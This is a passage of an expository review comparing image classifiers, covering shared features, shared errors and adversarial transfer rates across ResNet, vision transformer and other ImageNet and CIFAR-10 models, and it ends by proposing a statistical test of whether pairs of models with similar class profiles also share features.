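In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2024) trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on random selections of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured both the features and the errors of the networks. They defined a feature as a principal component of the activity in a network's second-to-last layer, a direction along which that activity varies a lot. They counted features in two networks as the same if their strengths were sufficiently correlated across the test images.

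They concluded that models with similar features make similar mistakes. More precisely, the lowest shared error among pairs of networks rose with the number of features they shared. This supports inferring shared errors from shared features, but not the reverse, because networks that share few features could still have a high shared error even if the minimum rises. The two measurements are also closely related, since a network calculates its answer directly from the activity in that layer. All 20 networks also had the same architecture.

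The study suggests how networks can agree on most images without sharing all their features. A few features appeared in many images, and most of the networks learned them. Many others were rare, and fewer networks learned each one. Images on which the networks were less confident tended to contain more of the rare features, which may be why the networks disagree on them.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet models with accuracies between 79% and 83%. For each pair, they took images that both models classified correctly, altered them slightly to fool one model, and measured how often the altered images also fooled the other. If two models are sensitive to the same small changes, they probably respond to some of the same properties of the image.

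The researchers reported the logarithm of this transfer rate. Converted back to percentages, the typical rates are:

| Models compared | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Same architecture, different settings such as learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Same architecture, different training methods | 26% | 31% |

Among the 69 architectures, the typical rate was only 15%. The type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, contributed most to the differences. Architecture matters a great deal by this measure, even though the class profiles of different architectures are often nearly as similar as the noise allows.

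The study also provides an indirect check on errors on unattacked images. Averaging two models' logits usually reduces error most when the models make different mistakes. Across all 2,346 pairs, the logarithm of the transfer rate had a correlation of −0.32 with the reduction in error. Models with more similar weaknesses therefore tended to gain less from being combined, as we would expect if they also shared more errors. But the relationship accounts for only about 10% of the variation, so two models' errors would be a poor guide to how similar their weaknesses are. The transfer rate did correlate strongly with the number of identical wrong answers, but those were answers to the attacked images.

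Hwang and colleagues also compared five adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The typical transfer rate was 23%, slightly below the 26% for ResNet-50 networks with different training methods. Adversarially trained networks could still be especially alike, since their resistance to attacks limits the transfer rate. In one of Benz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an attack lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 78.9% to 48.8%, so it succeeded on only about 38% of the images the network had classified correctly. If Hwang and colleagues' attacks were about as weak, a transfer rate of 23% would be more than half of the highest possible rate.

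In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) examined whether each network confused the classes it represented similarly. A network's final layer has a list of weights for each class, and the cosine between two lists indicates how similarly the network represents those classes. They paired the classes that were most similar by this measure, paired the classes that the network most often confused, and calculated the share of pairs that appeared in both sets. The two sets matched better in networks that grouped classes into narrower categories. A network's confusions can therefore partly reflect how it represents the classes, but that representation may simply mirror overlap between the classes themselves.

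### What different networks have in common

Different networks share much of what they represent, but far from all of it. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) showed 162 models 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs in the second-to-last layer and summarised these similarities with 50 dimensions. A dimension might have high values for food, for example, or for red things.

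They matched each dimension with its closest counterpart in every other model and averaged the agreement, correcting for chance. This universality score is near 0 for a dimension found in only one model and 1 for a dimension found in all of them. The highest score was 0.54, while separate analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84.

The dimensions that recurred most often mainly separated categories of object. In the tenth that recurred most often, about 78% of the variation was between categories, whereas in the tenth that recurred least often, about 71% was within them. People could rarely say what the photographs with the highest values on the least recurrent dimensions had in common. Yet the less recurrent dimensions contributed just as much as the more recurrent ones to a model's overall pattern of similarities.

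This may help explain why class profiles are so alike. A class average hides most of the variation within the class, which is where the models differ most. Two models could represent the same categories as similar and have high error rates on the same classes, yet respond to quite different details in each photograph.

Mahner and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture on universality among 64 models trained on the same ImageNet labels. This is compatible with the large effect that Hwang and colleagues found, because universality measures how much a model has in common with all the others. Convolutional networks and transformers could have equal scores even if each model mostly resembled others of its own type. The dimensions also describe what a model represents, which may include properties that don't affect its answers.

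How similar two networks appear also depends on the measure. In *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied several measures to 35 models trained on ImageNet. The measures that compare which images a model places close together clearly separated families of models. With one of these measures, the average similarity within families exceeded the average between families by nearly four standard deviations. The separation was weaker when they measured only how well a weighted sum of one model's activity predicted another's.

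A classifier's last layer computes weighted sums of features. If most models contain much the same information in a form that such a layer can use, they can give similar answers even when they represent that information differently. Similar errors would then be better evidence that the models share information than that they represent it in the same way.

Kondapaneni and colleagues found important differences between ordinary ImageNet models too. Most concepts in one model could be predicted fairly well from another, with correlations above 0.6, but some that affected a model's answers could not. For the class "barbell", a ResNet-50 had a concept that responded to hands and arms lifting weights. Predictions of this concept from the activity of a small vision transformer with similar overall accuracy were poor, and they were too high for pictures of weight plates and other gym equipment.

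None of these comparisons tests whether pairs of models with more similar class profiles also have more similar features. Hwang and colleagues' 69 models would suit such a test because their accuracies are close together. The test would correlate profile similarity with transfer rate across all 2,346 pairs, ideally after removing the effect of class overlap. Because each model appears in 68 pairs, the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence for a correlation. Shuffling the models' names in one of the two tables of pairwise values and recalculating the correlation many times would give a fairer baseline.
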